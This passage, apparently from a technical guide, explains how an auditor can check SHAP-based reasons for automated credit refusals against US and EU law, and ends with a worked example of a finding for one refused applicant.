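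The main US rules on giving reasons for refusing credit are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give accurate reasons and to include every factor that was a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

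Several details affect what an auditor has to check:

- The lender can name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough. An error in which factors reach the letter therefore matters more than a small error in their SHAP values.
- If an automatic rule caused the refusal, such as one for bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor. SHAP values for the credit model won't reveal it.
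- If an applicant passes the credit model but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review.
- Listing the key factors behind a credit score from another company isn't enough.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants at or just above the passing score or for all applicants. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results.

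These two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants | Shortfall, first comparison | Shortfall, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 10 |

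The debt ratio comes first in one comparison and payment history in the other. For an additive scorecard like this one, each shortfall equals the interventional SHAP value, computed with the comparison group as background data, with its sign reversed. SHAP therefore reproduces both methods exactly. When a model has interactions, no factor has its own points total, and the commentary gives no test for whether SHAP results are "substantially similar".

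On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on the reasons lenders give for refusals, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately reflect the decision. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that requirement comes from the regulation and its commentary, not from the circulars.

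### US law on unequal outcomes

The rules on unequal outcomes have changed more. Disparate impact is when a neutral-looking policy falls more heavily on a protected group without a legitimate justification. In a final rule published in April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB took the position that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

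Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rollback of fair lending rules. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced the suit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes that suit as the second.

A bank still has good reason to compare outcomes between groups. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, which matters for mortgage lenders. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict anti-discrimination rules. In the rent example, the bank's legal position could depend on the type of loan and the state, although the SHAP values would not change.

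In Colorado, banks will also have to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. A list of the top four SHAP values would not meet that requirement, because it would leave out the other data.

### The US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and AI models such as credit scores, but not generative or agentic AI.

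The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The agencies mention "interpretability measures" only once in their guidance, as something that may be more practical for some models than examining their theory. They don't name SHAP or set a limit on error. Their advice on review and vendor models is more useful to an auditor of attributions. They recommend critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. They also expect banks to validate models bought from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code or data secret. If a vendor supplies both the model and the explanations, the auditor should at least get permission to run the model on altered rows.

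### EU law

The leading EU case began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

The information has to concern the individual case, so a generic chart of mean absolute SHAP values would be a poor answer. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough either, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains.

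The Court also suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article that quotes the Court's press release, compares this to a counterfactual explanation. A bank needs to query the model directly to support this kind of claim.

A company can't refuse to disclose information about its model simply by calling the model a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The regulator or court may therefore be able to examine the settings and saved data behind an auditor's finding.

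The revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a separate right. Its provisions have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover credit assessments that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. SmarterArticles describes rights to a clear explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 would take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so a bank should check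 the current text before relying on that date.

None of these US or EU texts requires lenders to use a particular attribution method or sets a numerical tolerance for error. A lender therefore has to show that the particular reasons it gave were accurate, and can't defend a SHAP value by claiming that SHAP is legally approved.

### Tests of explanation tools in lending

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the US non-profit research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested open-source explanation tools and tools from seven companies on models of consumer credit risk. Some tools reliably identified features that mattered to the models' decisions, but no single tool was best for every model and purpose. A bank therefore has to test a tool on its own model rather than rely on the tool's reputation or on good results with another lender's model.

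### Explanations from a party with an interest

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the law often relies on explanations where they are least trustworthy. A bank that has refused a loan wants to defend its decision, while the applicant may want to challenge it. A complex model has no single correct explanation, and the bank chooses which one to give. The applicant can't check that explanation without access to the model. A regulator with access could test the model directly, so would need the explanation less.

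Sarpong and Commey take a milder view of attributions that depend on the baseline. They consider this dependence a fault only if the analyst doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. Stating the baseline and acknowledging other possible results helps readers who can repeat the calculation, but most applicants can't.

The argument is also weaker once an independent party chooses the value function, background data and output scale, because the bank can no longer choose among several valid answers. The attributions might still not measure what the auditor needs to know, so Bordt and colleagues are right that direct tests are stronger evidence. But an auditor can save time by using attributions to decide which of many features to test first.

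Whoever chooses the settings can influence the result, so the auditor should fix them before seeing any attributions.

### A checklist and its credit example

In July 2026, the researchers Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist, which is not an industry standard. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, the features and how the analyst grouped them, and the reference data. The next four cover the method's value function, its way of sampling coalitions, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and any approximation error. The last three cover the evidence, namely randomisation tests, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

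The example entry covers a boosted-tree model that predicts default from 14 columns. It reports interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows, an infidelity of 0.012, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. The entry is only a few lines long, which makes it a useful template for a bank, but an auditor should improve on it in several places.

Sarpong and Commey say their example has no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, but if the 1,000 background rows are a random sample, the choice of rows adds variation. The square root of the infidelity is 0.11. If that figure is on the probability scale, it is a large error for a model whose cut-off might be 0.20. Sarpong and Commey also ask for at least one measure of stability, but their example doesn't include one. They report a randomisation test with "random weights" without explaining how they randomised the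 trees.

A bigger gap for auditors is that the checklist has no item for the claim itself or for querying the model directly. A bank could complete all ten items and still tell an applicant, wrongly, that one change would have reversed the decision.

### A finding for one refused applicant

Suppose a bank refuses anyone with a predicted probability of default above 0.20, and an applicant's prediction is 0.34. The bank's letter gives two reasons, high credit utilisation and late payments. The auditor compares the applicant with people whom the bank only just approved, whose average prediction is 0.18. The SHAP values therefore have to add up to 0.16. The auditor runs the explanation five times, drawing 500 new background rows from this group each time:

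| Factor | Average SHAP value | Range over five runs | Average prediction after replacing only this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 0.070 | 0.066 to 0.074 | 0.25 |
| Late payments | 0.052 | 0.048 to 0.055 | 0.27 |
| Length of credit history | 0.021 | 0.017 to 0.026 | 0.32 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.019 | 0.015 to 0.024 | 0.32 |
| Eight other features together | −0.002 | −0.005 to 0.001 | 0.34 |

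The last column uses replacement values from the comparison group. Replacing utilisation and late payments together lowers the average prediction to 0.22, and no other pair lowers it as much. The auditor also runs the model on three specific versions of the applicant's row and gets predictions of 0.24 with utilisation at 30% of the credit limit, 0.25 with no late payments, and 0.19 with both changes.

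The finding could read:

> The bank refused this application because the model's predicted probability of default was 0.34, above the cut-off of 0.20. No automatic rule or manual review affected the decision. The evidence supports both reasons in the bank's letter. In all five runs, credit utilisation raised the prediction most and late payments came second, compared with applicants whom the bank only just approved. Length of credit history and recent inquiries contributed less, and the runs did not establish which of them mattered more. Neither lowering utilisation to 30% nor having no late payments would have changed the decision alone, but both together would have brought the prediction below the cut-off. This applies only to the model in use on the date of the refusal and does not predict how the applicant would repay a loan. The SHAP values do not show whether the model discriminates.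 In the same quarter, the bank refused 31% of women and 24% of men, and a separate review should examine that difference.

The finding leaves out the SHAP values themselves, because a reader could easily mistake 0.070 for the amount by which the prediction would fall. They belong in an appendix, together with the following:

- **Decision:** the model version, the applicant's row as the model received it, the cut-off, and any automatic rules.
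- **Output and features:** whether the values are in probability or log-odds, and how the auditor combined the columns of each categorical feature.
- **Comparison:** the value function, the reason for choosing the comparison group, and a saved copy of the background rows.
- **Computation:** the software version, the TreeSHAP or KernelSHAP settings, and the seeds.
- **Variation:** the number of runs, the range of each value, and any ties.
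- **Tests of the method:** the results against exact values and randomised models, with at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.
- **Direct queries:** every altered row that the auditor tried, with the model's output, including those that did not support the finding.
- **Weaknesses:** strongly correlated features, and how often the calculation used rows that could not exist.
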